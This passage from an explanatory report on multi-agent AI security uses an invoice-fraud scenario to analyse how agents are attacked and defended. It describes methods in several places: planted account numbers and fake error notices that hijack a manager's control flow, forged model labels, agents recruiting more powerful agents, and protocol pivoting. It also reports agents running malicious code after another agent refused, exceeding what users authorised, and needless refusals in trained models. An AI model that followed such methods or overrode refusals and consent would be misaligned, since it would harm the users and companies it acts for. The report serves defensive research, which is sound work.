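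In another respect, invoice C is the easier attack. The coding agents could read evidence of harm, and some managers declined to delegate, but nothing in a new account number marks it as fraudulent. To find the problem, the manager would have to compare the number with the company's records, which it can't access in this system.

The second form would require an agent that can edit what the specialist loads at the start of each conversation. The payments specialist can't do this, since its only tool makes payments. But suppose the company lets the manager save notes about suppliers, and the harness adds those notes to the specialist's standing instructions. The manager could then save the attacker's account as the supplier's new one. When the supplier's next genuine invoice arrived, the specialist would send that money to the attacker too, even though the invoice contained no planted note.

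### What developers have changed

He and colleagues mention no reply from the developers of the six harnesses. Li and colleagues reported their findings to the developers of all 12 harnesses they studied. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged the findings, and versions of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline, another coding harness, released since then reduce the threats described. Those fixes address the findings of Li and colleagues, but they may not protect a manager's briefs.

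Changes to Codex since version 0.138.0, the version He and colleagues tested, have mainly concerned standing instructions and permissions. Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.150.0* (2026) reports that a project the user had not marked as trusted could still supply standing instructions until that version was released in late August. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists two related fixes from November. One keeps a project's configuration switched off in untrusted folders when Codex runs a task non-interactively, and the other preserves existing restrictions in conversations that Codex starts. These changes make the second form harder and limit what a misled subagent can do. The notes for late October to mid-November list no change in how Codex labels a brief, although release notes often leave out internal changes.

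OpenAI's newer multi-agent service, still in beta, takes a step towards separate labels. It gives messages between agents their own type and labels each item with the name of the agent that produced it, according to OpenAI's developer guide. With that information, a model could learn to give a manager's brief less authority than a user's request, but the separate type does not determine how much authority a brief should have. All agents in the service also share the same tools, so a misled subagent could use any tool the manager can.

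Since version 2.1.166 of Anthropic's Claude Code, messages relayed from other Claude sessions "no longer carry user authority", according to the official list of changes quoted in Context Studios' *Claude Code 2.1.166*. The receiving session refuses permission requests that arrive this way. A later version added a guard against acting on fabricated approvals in a conversation, according to Anthropic's release notes. Version 2.1.210 came after both changes, but He and colleagues still achieved every objective through delegation when they tested it.

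Treating briefs the same way would be harder. A session can refuse another session's request for permission and continue its own work, but a subagent has no work beyond its brief. Developers would need to let a brief assign work without treating it as proof of the user's approval.

Newer models may also resist better. Willison quotes Anthropic's account of an evaluation it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which used July 2026 versions of Claude Code and Codex. None of 720 prompt injection attempts across 72 scenarios succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, where a permission reviewer checks the agent's actions. Anthropic (2026) made that mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans from 14 August. All three models are newer than Opus 4.8, which He and colleagues used. But ordinary injection also failed against Opus 4.8 in all their tests, so the new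 result is evidence about delegation only if some of the 72 scenarios included delegation.

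## How false reports and recruited agents redirect the work

In the attacks described so far, the manager passed an outsider's text to a specialist as an instruction. An outsider can also influence which specialist the manager calls by planting a false report about the state of the work. The manager's choice may also depend on which model appears to have written a report. In products where agents can call each other directly, text that reaches a weak agent can lead it to enlist a stronger one without going through a manager.

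### False status reports

Triedman and colleagues divide what agents send each other into data, which is content such as the text of an invoice, and metadata, which is information about the work, such as error messages and progress updates. A manager reads both, but it relies on the metadata to decide which agent to call next. The order in which a system calls its agents and tools is its control flow, so an attack on that decision is called control-flow hijacking.

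A simple attack begins when a user asks what a file contains. The manager sends a worker to read it. The text inside is written to look like an error message for a file that opens only when run as a program. The worker reports this error as the result of its attempt. The manager, still trying to finish the user's task, calls the agent that can run code, and the program in the file gives the attacker control of the machine.

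The worker follows its orders to read the file and report what happened. The manager also behaves as its designers intended. The attack exploits the manager's ability to recover from errors, which makes it much more useful than a fixed script.

In the invoice system, the tampered file for invoice C could hold a fake notice from the accounting software instead of a new account number. According to the notice, the file stays locked until the company confirms its identity with a small payment. The worker reports that it could not read invoice C and gives the reason. The manager had planned to call the payments specialist only for invoices that matched a purchase order, but now it has an obstacle to remove, and only the specialist can make payments. Unlike the false account number, which changed what the manager told the specialist, the false notice gives the manager a reason to call the specialist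 for an unplanned payment.

### Tests on three frameworks

Triedman and colleagues tested AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems, and changed them as little as possible. They tried three of AutoGen's methods for choosing the next agent. Magentic-One has a manager that keeps a written record of the task, Selector has a manager that keeps no such record, and Round-Robin calls the agents in a fixed order. The models were two versions of GPT-4o and two of Gemini 1.5, all from 2024.

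In the main experiment, the user asked about a web page that directed the system to a harmful file. The researchers wrote three versions of the false error and two of the user's request, and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 60 runs per pairing of control method and model. They had altered the code-running agent to record the attack and stop just before it would have run the program.

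| Framework and control method | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Stated average | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 58% | 66.8% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | 64% | 69.8% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 58% | 76.5% |
| CrewAI, default manager | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested | 53% | 52.5% |
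| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 45% | 48.5% |

Triedman and colleagues put the attack's success rate at 45% to 64%, averaged across models, but the plain means of their own figures range from 48.5% to 76.5%. The averages in the three AutoGen rows were probably swapped with those from another experiment, in which the harmful file was already on the user's computer, because each experiment's stated averages match the other's plain means. With either set of averages, the attack worked in roughly half of the runs or more, so the error doesn't affect the conclusion.

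Ordinary prompt injection, using three texts from earlier studies, succeeded in 0% or 1% of runs on the four setups for which the researchers give a figure. GPT-4o never ran the harmful program when the user openly asked for it, but systems running on GPT-4o ran it in 58% to 90% of cases when a false error led them to it. As in He and colleagues' tests, the borrowed texts make the comparison with ordinary injection a little unfair. The comparison with the open request is more informative because it shows that a system can do something its underlying model refuses to do when the user asks.

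When the researchers replaced the web page with a screenshot of it, AutoGen still ran the program in about 30% of runs. A filter that searches page text for suspicious phrases would have missed this attack because a screenshot contains no searchable text.

Using a stronger model as the manager did not make the system safer either. On CrewAI, Triedman and colleagues also tried to make the system collect personal details about its user and send them to the attacker. This succeeded in 18% to 65% of runs with GPT-4o as the manager and in 3% to 42% with GPT-4o-mini. They think GPT-4o was more reliable at finishing the several steps involved, including the attacker's.

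AutoGen's Round-Robin method called the agents in a fixed order, with no manager choosing the next one, yet the attack did at least as well as under the other AutoGen methods. The agent that ran code still got its turn and could see part of what the other agents had written. A fixed order probably protects a system only if it leaves out the dangerous agent or limits what reaches it.

These models are so old that the exact rates are a poor guide to systems of late 2026. But the pattern seems to have lasted. He and colleagues found a similar gap with 2026 models, although their attacks used relabelled briefs rather than false errors.

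### Refusals that did not hold

Some agents in these experiments refused or warned of the danger, but the system went ahead anyway. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading worker then wrote a harmful program of its own, with a comment saying it was dangerous and nobody should execute it, and the agent responsible for running code executed it.

In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent saw that the program was malicious and put warnings beside the code. It then told the manager that its step had succeeded, and the manager ordered it to run the program. In another run, the manager suspected the file was unsafe and decided to find a safe way to read it. It made a dummy file and practised on that, then noticed that this was not the file the user wanted. It returned to the real file and executed it.

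In one breach, the user asked an AutoGen system only to describe a harmless file in a folder that also held several attack files. After finishing the task, the system explored the folder, found one of the attack files and ran it.

Triedman and colleagues don't count these cases, so it is unclear how common they are, but the cases do show why one agent's refusal protects less than it appears to. A manager can mistake a refusal for an ordinary failed step, which managers are designed to work around. If the payments specialist declined to pay invoice C and reported only "payment not completed", the manager might well try again with firmer instructions or look for another agent with access to the bank. To prevent this, the specialist would have to report why it refused, and the manager would have to treat the refusal as a decision to stop.

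### Reports from a trusted name

When several subagents report on the same matter, the manager has to decide which report to act on. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether managers base that decision on the evidence or on the subagent's apparent identity. Harnesses often show the manager which model each subagent runs on, which helps it save expensive models for difficult work. This model label is only text, though, and an attacker may be able to change it.

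The study uses 30 scenarios, each with a hazard such as a web page containing planted instructions. A manager directs four subagents. Three work for the user, and one has a private goal that leads towards the harm. The manager cannot change files itself, so any damage has to go through a subagent it has authorised. The researchers produced 1,890 tasks by varying the labels, the private goal and the number of subagents the manager had to consult. They ran these on 16 combinations of manager and harness and obtained 27,826 valid runs. Eight models served as managers, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, so this evidence is much more current than that of Triedman and colleagues.

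In one run, a user asked for more disk space and mentioned an installed cleaning program. The program's script would delete every cache directory. The researchers had reversed the subagents' model-family labels, so a subagent from another family appeared to belong to the manager's own. The manager let that subagent run the cleaner, while the subagent that was actually from its family only inspected the script. Another subagent checked the result after the deletion, and the task ended as a success.

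The main result is that when another subagent contradicted the risky one, the manager still followed the risky subagent's advice or let it do the work in 72.0% of runs on average, ranging from 48.0% to 100% across the 16 combinations. Mao and colleagues list only 760 runs in which the risky subagent's authority outlasted a contradiction, under 3% of the total, so some of the 16 percentages probably rest on few runs. A language model judged the runs, with a kappa of 0.72 against expert labels.

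Even when the manager had to consult all four subagents, 48.8% of tasks produced no contradicting evidence. When one of the four recommended something dangerous, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. Consulting more agents brought in more support for the risky advice as well as more evidence against it.

False labels had their largest effect early in a run. The manager obtained the risky response in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were true and in 74.6% when they were reversed. The effect on the system's final action was much smaller, with the share of tasks in which the risky response governed that action rising from 18.1% to 25.3%. The labels may not explain all of that rise, because in the examples Mao and colleagues compare, the models behind the subagents change along with the labels.

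The timing of the manager's correction mattered more than any label. In tasks where all four subagents reported and contradicting evidence arrived, the risk spread in 13.4% of cases if the manager corrected itself before the first action, and in 56.5% if it did so afterwards. Once a dangerous action was complete, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases. A payment to a fraudulent account would be at least as hard to undo as most of these actions, so a second worker's report that the account on invoice C had changed would be of little use if it arrived after the transfer.

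Mao and colleagues tested two remedies involving the labels, with MiniMax M3 as the manager in three harnesses. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements, though the final harm still rose slightly in two of the harnesses. Keeping the labels and proving to the manager that they were genuine increased the final harm in all three, most clearly under OpenCode, where the score rose from 17.6 to 24.1. The researchers attribute this increase to the proof making the labels more credible. The result should concern designers who hope to secure handoffs with identity certificates, because a genuine subagent can still have read a poisoned document.

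### Weak agents that recruit strong ones

A worker in the invoice system has to go through the manager to reach another agent, and the manager could refuse the request. But some commercial products let agents find and call each other directly.

AppOmni, a company that secures business software, demonstrated the danger in November 2025 on Now Assist, the AI feature of ServiceNow's workplace platform. By default, Now Assist placed agents in the same team and let them discover one another. A user with few rights could plant text in a record such as a support ticket. When a colleague with more rights later asked a harmless agent to deal with the ticket, the agent read the text and enlisted a more powerful agent. This second agent worked with the colleague's rights, so it could read or change records that the first user could not.

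This closely resembles Hardy's compiler, with the colleague's rights in place of the compiler's licence. AppOmni did not consider it a bug in the model, because the agents behaved as the default settings allowed. ServiceNow replied that the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. AppOmni advised requiring human approval for powerful agents and putting agents with different duties in separate teams. With separate teams in an accounts department, the worker that reads invoices could not find the payments specialist.

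Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied agents that may belong to different organisations. Such agents can use Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google introduced in 2025, to find other agents and exchange tasks with them. An A2A conversation can run over several messages, and each side remembers the earlier ones. Unit 42 built a financial assistant that questioned a remote research agent controlled by an attacker. Before returning its answer, the research agent added further requests to the same conversation. In one demonstration the assistant revealed its instructions and chat history, and in another it bought shares its user had not asked for.

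Unit 42 blamed the trust between the two agents, not a flaw in the protocol. Its case is harsher than the others in that the agent at the other end is also hostile and can adapt its requests to the replies it gets. Triedman and colleagues assume that every agent is honest and only the documents are hostile.

### Protocol pivoting

In 2026 the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin gave the name "protocol pivoting" to an attack that passes from one agent protocol to another. He described it in an internet draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force and that has no official standing. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) describes four steps. First, an agent reads a planted instruction. The instruction leads it to call a tool on an internal service through MCP, a common standard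 for connecting agents to tools. The agent then delegates a task through A2A to a second agent, which inherits the trust that others place in the first. Finally, the second agent deals with an outside service under the first agent's identity. The draft describes the pattern as needing more analysis and reports no test of the whole chain.

Mohiuddin appeared in the news in October over faults in MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. The servers would send a request to an address that an agent supplied without checking where it led, so anyone who could steer the agent could make the server contact internal systems that outsiders cannot reach. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, JPMorgan, the software company Weaviate, France's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang all fixed the fault. Google's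 fault received a severity score of 8.0 out of 10, and the company's notice credits Mohiuddin. Much of the rest relies on his own account, including his statement that five US federal government servers still have open faults. Infobae mentions another fault, which scored only 2.7, that the security company Rapid7 has also fixed.

These faults are evidence for the second of the four steps. Google's server would have been just as vulnerable to a single agent. A French article, *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, described the attacks as proofs of concept but reported that in every case an attacker could get one agent to pass malicious instructions to others. The published details of Google's fix concern redirects and network addresses, and don't support that claim.

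Here too, the evidence that these attacks work is much stronger than any evidence that criminals have used them. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* opens with the statement that attackers exploit the trust between agents, but all the cases it describes are Mohiuddin's demonstrations. AppOmni and Unit 42 also staged their attacks themselves, and Triedman and colleagues worked in a laboratory without touching any live service.

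The same article reports an objection from Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec, who regards protocol pivoting as essentially a kind of prompt injection. He seems to be right about how the attack starts, since Mohiuddin's first step is an injected instruction. The later steps are not very new either, because an agent that acts on inherited trust is a confused deputy. But calling the whole attack prompt injection could lead a designer to put every defence at the point where the first agent reads the document. The second agent never sees that document. It receives a task from the first agent, which it trusts, and a filter that looks for planted instructions in web pages and files isn't designed to examine that task.

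## The case for training specialists to weigh the source of an instruction

The payments specialist has to read its brief before it can act, so it has a chance to notice an improper order. One view is that the trust boundary therefore belongs in the specialist model. Developers would train the model to consider where an instruction came from and how much authority that source has, and to refuse orders that exceed that authority.

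### Why the model might be the right place

Briefs are written in open-ended language, and words that are harmless in one conversation can be an order in another. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), a study of reasoning models, defines each message *m* as having a fixed level of privilege but a request, written ψ_I(*m*, *C*), that depends on the surrounding context *C*. In the study's example, a tool response contains no request in one conversation, but in another the same text implies a request to share project details, which the system message forbids.

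A program could check the account number on invoice C against a list. It would have more trouble with the brief "settle invoice C the way the supplier has asked", because seeing the danger requires understanding that the sentence lets the supplier's document determine the account.

A trained disposition also stays with the model when a company changes its harness. Li and colleagues found that 12 harnesses differed in the level they assigned to the same file, so a check written for one may not suit another. A model trained to distrust tool output can do so in all of them, and may recognise tricks that nobody listed in advance.

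OpenAI, which has published much of the work on this training, calls it "a key part of safe deployment" in *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026). But OpenAI also warns in its Model Spec that it cannot deal with every risk through the model's behaviour alone. The most defensible version of the view is therefore that the specialist should be the main boundary, with other safeguards behind it.

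### How the training works

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) introduced this kind of training at OpenAI. They compared the models of the time to a computer that runs every program with full control of the machine. Their remedy was an early version of OpenAI's ranking of role labels, without a separate level for developer messages.

A lower-ranked instruction may agree or conflict with a higher-ranked one. A chatbot that sells cars should switch to Spanish when a user asks, but it should not obey a user who tells it to sell a car for $1. The researchers made separate training examples for the two cases:

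- For instructions that agree, they took a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish", split it into parts and placed the parts at different ranks. The model learned to give the answer it would have given to the whole request.
- For instructions that conflict, they added a hostile instruction at a low rank. The model learned to answer as if it had never seen that instruction, or to refuse if it could not sensibly continue.

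For web pages, they trained a second model to write prompt injections that fooled the first, and treated every instruction in a search result as one the first model should ignore.

The trained version of GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted attacks up to 63% better than a comparison model. On kinds of attack left out of its training, including injections through tools other than the browser, the improvement reached 34%. This is some evidence that the model learned a general rule about rank and not just a set of suspicious phrases. Writing the ranking into the system message without any training worked much less well. However, the trained model answered fewer harmless requests in two tests designed to provoke unnecessary refusals.

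With invoice C, a worker trained to answer as if the hostile text were absent might leave out the note and report the account printed on the original invoice. The money would go to the right place, but the manager would not learn that someone had tampered with the file. Anthropic's standard for instructions in a shared email is more useful because a worker that met it would report the note.

Later researchers tried other ways of teaching the ranking. According to *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026), Wu and colleagues gave each rank its own embedding, a numerical signal that accompanies the text, and Zheng and colleagues trained models to reason about conflicts. The study extends this reasoning to instructions in images, which would matter to an accounts department that receives scanned invoices.

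Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning in *IH-Challenge*, where a model tries many responses and receives a reward for the good ones. Each exercise contains a high-ranked rule, such as never revealing a PIN. An attacking model writes a lower-ranked message, tests it on the model in training and revises it. The model in training earns a reward if a short program confirms that its response followed the higher-ranked rule. Some exercises contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and refusing them counts as a failure. Training GPT-5-Mini this way raised its average score across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%.

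Guo and colleagues also define the correct behaviour exactly. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions of the *i*-th role, counting down from the highest. The model narrows its choices one role at a time:

- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one response satisfies both;
- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, if none does.

A lower-ranked instruction therefore counts whenever it is compatible with everything above it, and the model ignores it otherwise.

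### Hierarchies with many levels

Four or five ranks are too few for many agent systems. A payments specialist might need to distinguish company policy, the finance director, an ordinary user, a manager agent and a worker agent, but current role labels would put several at the same level. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes labeling each instruction with a number that shows its privilege level. A general rule at the start of the input tells the model which instruction to follow when two conflict. The numbers can apply to any stretch of text, so one message can contain instructions of different ranks.

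The researchers tested this idea on 853 tasks with up to 12 privilege levels. In the coding half, the model had to write a working program while following style rules, some of which contradicted each other. If one rule required indenting with tabs and another with spaces, the model had to follow the one with the higher privilege. The conflicts were open, with no attempt to deceive the model. A task counted as a success only if the model satisfied every winning instruction and, in the coding half, the program worked.

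Zhang and colleagues ran the tasks with two ways of numbering the instructions. One ranks them, with 1 as the highest rank, and the other scores them, with the larger score taking priority.

| Model | Success with ranks | Success with scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.7% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.4% | 34.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 34.1% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.2% | 28.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.3% | 26.6% |

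These rates somewhat understate how well the models rank instructions, because one mistake among many instructions fails the whole task. But the number of levels clearly matters. Success on the coding tasks fell by 6.8 to 24.1 points when the researchers went from six levels without conflicts to twelve with up to eleven conflicts, while keeping the number of winning style rules constant. By contrast, OpenAI reported over 99% for GPT-5 on tests with two levels.

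The models were also sensitive to details that should not matter. When the researchers changed the scores slightly but kept their order, at least 8% of the coding results switched between success and failure for five of the six models tested. More reasoning helped GPT-5.4, whose success rate on the coding tasks rose from 15.5% with no reasoning to 60.9% at the highest setting.

Newer models have replaced all of these, and Zhang and colleagues did not train any model on their tasks. The results therefore show that these models' skill with a few levels did not carry over to many, but not how much training with many levels would help.

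### What OpenAI and Anthropic expect of an agent

OpenAI calls its chain of command "a framework for deciding which instructions should apply in a given situation". Zhang and colleagues list its five levels as root, system, developer, user and guideline. None is specifically for another agent, so the authority of an agent's message depends on its role label.

OpenAI updated the Model Spec on 18 August 2026. The main changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* concern teenagers, false premises and clarity about what a model can do. They do not include a new rule for messages between agents.

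Under Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, Claude treats an instruction according to the sender's role in the conversation, and a manager counts as an operator or user. He et al. describe Anthropic's hierarchy as explicitly non-strict, so a higher-ranked party doesn't win every conflict.

OpenAI and Anthropic agree that a returned result is not an order. They also reach much the same answer about briefs, although OpenAI goes by the message's label and Anthropic by the sender's role. The two approaches differ less in practice than in theory, because a specialist relies largely on the label to work out who sent a message. Under either approach, the payments specialist has good reason to treat the manager's brief much like a user's request.

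### When an agent passes on an approval

Suppose the manager writes, "Pay invoice B. The user has approved it," but the user was never asked. The manager may have misread a report or relied on a planted note containing a false claim of approval.

If authority depends only on the label, the specialist cannot distinguish this sentence from the user's own approval, because the harness presents both as user messages. In one of He and colleagues' tests, a permission reviewer mistook a manager's words for the user's explicit approval.

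Anthropic's roles suggest a more careful reading. If a worker tells the manager that the user has agreed, its message is information about an approval, and the manager still has to decide whether to believe it. A brief is harder to classify because the manager has authority over the specialist. But that authority came from the user, who kept the decision about invoice B, so the manager can assign the work of paying invoices but can't approve this one. The specialist should treat the sentence as a report that someone gave approval, and look for the user's own answer before it sends €7,200.

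Claude Code already treats messages between separate sessions similarly, in that a relayed message no longer has the user's authority. But that change came with a new version of the harness, so it is weak evidence that training alone can produce the same caution.

### Invoice C and a perfect ranking

Now suppose that training works completely, and the specialist always follows the highest-ranked source. It has standing instructions to pay invoices that the manager sends, and a brief to pay €3,900 for invoice C to the attacker's account. Under Guo and colleagues' rule, the specialist looks for a response that satisfies both. Nothing in its input conflicts, and making the payment satisfies both, so the specialist pays the attacker even with a perfect ranking.

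The wrong label on the brief explains only part of this. If the harness ranked the brief below the user's instruction, the two instructions would still be compatible, so the specialist would still pay under the same rule. If the harness labelled the brief as tool output and the specialist ignored all orders in tool output, as Wallace and colleagues trained their model to do, it would refuse to pay invoice A as well as invoice C.

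Chu's survey sketches a more general theorem about such failures, that a control at one layer of an agent system has no power to detect an attack at another. If so, training the model cannot reveal a fault in how agents pass messages. "No power" seems too strong, because a few subagents in experiments by He and colleagues did inspect a dangerous program and ask the user about it. But that program contained evidence of harm, whereas the payments specialist sees only an ordinary account number.

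Ranking would help if the brief conflicted with a higher-ranked rule. The company could write in the specialist's system message, "Pay suppliers only at the account in our records, and ask the user about any other." If a brief then named a new account, the specialist would follow the system message, even if the brief were labelled as coming from a user. Guo and colleagues' results are encouraging here because their exercises were similar, with a lower-ranked message trying to make the model break a fixed rule. The specialist would still need access to the company's records, which it lacks in this system, and someone would have to think of the rule beforehand.

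### Finer labels and trained scepticism

Defenders of training can reply that the problem is today's crude labels, and that developers can improve the labels and train models to use them. Some of the necessary information already exists. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* explains that the agent names in the company's new service also record which agent works under which.

For invoice C, though, the agent's name would not be enough. The manager wrote the brief, and the outsider supplied only the account number in it. A useful label would have to mark the account number separately. Zhang and colleagues' numbering allows this, but they assume that a trusted party, such as the harness, assigns the correct privilege numbers. To do so here, the harness would have to know that the manager had copied the account number from a worker's report about an outside file. Otherwise the specialist would treat the account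 number as coming from the manager. Zhang and colleagues also warn that an attacker could write a high privilege number into planted text, so models would have to learn which privilege numbers to believe.

There is better evidence that models can learn to doubt a claim of authority. Guo and colleagues tested their model on a kind of attack they had not used in training, in which a lower-ranked message contained a fake system message that gave the attacker authority. The trained model resisted these attacks significantly better than the original. A false approval in a brief also claims authority that the writer lacks. However, the fake system message sat inside a message whose real label showed its lower rank. A brief that reaches the specialist as a user message has no label showing that the approval is false, so the model would have to doubt a message that its training has mostly taught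 it to obey.

He and colleagues argue that ordinary training data strengthens that habit, because in most recorded conversations the model does what the system and user messages tell it. Developers would need many examples in which a message labeled as the user's deserves only partial trust. Neither Wallace and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues included another agent as a separate source in their training, so their results don't show how well a model would learn this.

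Such examples would also have to include genuine approvals, or the specialist might learn to reject every approval. When Guo and colleagues left out the exercises that penalize needless refusals, the model's average helpfulness score in safety tests fell from 0.773 to 0.613, while its safety score rose only from 0.957 to 0.974. A payments specialist with the same fault would block the payment to the attacker but also hold up invoice B after the user had really approved it.

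## The case for a reviewer at every handoff

Even a perfectly trained payments specialist cannot compare its brief with the user's request, because its input doesn't contain the request. A permission reviewer, a separate model that allows or blocks an action before it runs, can make that comparison if the harness gives it the user's original request. On this view, the trust boundary belongs at every handoff and before every risky action.

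A separate reviewer also has no task to finish. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, argue that an agent trained to complete tasks is under pressure to treat an approval step as an obstacle. The managers Triedman and colleagues tested behaved similarly when they ordered that a program be run despite the coding agent's warnings.

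The reviewer also doesn't need to know why an action is wrong. The payment may conflict with what the user asked for whether the specialist misread a legitimate brief or followed text planted by an attacker.

### What the reviewer receives

Claude Code's auto mode is a detailed example of such a reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the March 2026 version. Until then, users could approve risky actions one by one, confine the agent to a restricted environment or switch the checks off. Users who kept the approval prompts accepted 93% of them, and Anthropic worried that they had stopped reading what they approved.

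The harness lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without review, since a developer can inspect the edits later. Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and requests to start a subagent go to the reviewer. In the invoice system, the reviewer would therefore check both the manager's briefs and the specialist's payments.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's prose so the agent cannot persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved. It also removes everything the tools returned, which keeps planted text away from the reviewer. If a file contains an instruction to send passwords to a website, the reviewer can block the transfer without reading the file, because the user never asked for the transfer.

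Anthropic also tested the reviewer with other combinations of inputs. When the prose and tool results were included, it did worse on actions that went beyond the user's request. When given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

### Two stages of classification

In the first stage, the reviewer is told to err on the side of blocking and gives a one-word verdict without reasoning. If it finds no problem, the action runs. If it objects, a second stage examines the same input, this time with the reviewer told to reason carefully, and the second verdict determines whether the action runs. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage runs only occasionally.

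The reviewer is instructed to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For instance, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them. After a block, the agent is told why and instructed to find a safer way without working around the decision. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system brings in the user, so a manager cannot retry indefinitely.

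### Checks at delegation, during the work and on return

When a manager delegates a task, the reviewer compares the brief with the user's messages and can deny the request, which stops the subagent from starting. Anthropic put a check at this point because the brief can still be recognised as the manager's choice. After the handoff, the brief carries a new label that makes the task look fully authorised.

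While the subagent works, each of its actions goes through the same process as the manager's. Anthropic's current documentation, *permission modes*, adds that the reviewer checks the messages agents send one another during the work.

When a subagent hands back its work, the reviewer examines what the subagent did and, in the current version, its final report. The earlier check cannot replace this one, because an attacker can still influence a subagent with a harmless brief through something it reads. For example, the reviewer has no reason to deny a brief to read three invoices, and the subagent opens the one that has been tampered with only after that check.

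If the reviewer finds a problem when a subagent returns its report, it only adds a warning to the report. This preserves useful work when the reviewer is mistaken, but it leaves the decision to the manager. In the experiments by Mao and colleagues, managers often stayed with a risky subagent after another subagent had contradicted it. A warning at this stage also comes too late to stop a payment, so the return check is more useful for the worker than for the payments specialist.

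### How often reviewers are wrong

Anthropic published error rates for the March version on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts at data theft | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Ordinary action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |

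An action is overeager when the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, as the specialist does when it pays invoice B. The second stage removed most of the needless blocks but let more dangerous actions through. The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) has not agreed to a command that overwrites the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. This weakness would matter a lot for payments, where the action is routine and the main question is whether the user consented.

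OpenAI's Auto-review for Codex has a similar record. It reviews requests to act outside the sandbox, the restricted area in which the agent normally works. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate for prompt injections fell to 90.2% when deletions and tampering were included, but the researchers considered many of the additional misses too minor to block. In use at OpenAI, the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests.

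*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode with requests that deliberately left the limits of the user's permission unclear. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* summarises the result as an 81.0% miss rate in a study of 253 actions that changed something, largely because file edits bypassed the reviewer. A payment would not bypass the reviewer in the same way, so that figure is a poor estimate for the invoice system. But it does show that even an accurate reviewer cannot catch a harmful action that the harness never sends it.

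### Comparison with human approval

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode with 1,053 paid testers working on a coding exercise. During each session, the research company running the study replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused six that auto mode allowed. Neither caught 110 of the commands.

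The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

Anthropic was assessing its own product, in a setting that may have favoured it. The testers had no project of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than an accountant paying out the company's money. People also pay more attention to some decisions than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. The study is good evidence for automating repetitive, routine prompts, but weak evidence for taking the decision about invoice B away from the user. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

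Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The Trajectory Labs prompt injection tests measure a reviewer's effect more clearly. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. For the newest Claude models, the average attack success rate was only 0.09% without a reviewer, so the reviewer contributed little to their perfect score in auto mode.

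Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but wants more independent confirmation. He doubts any version could stop an attack in which a project's instructions tell the agent to fetch files with a malicious program before running its tests, because the command would look like an ordinary part of the job.

### Invoices B and C under review

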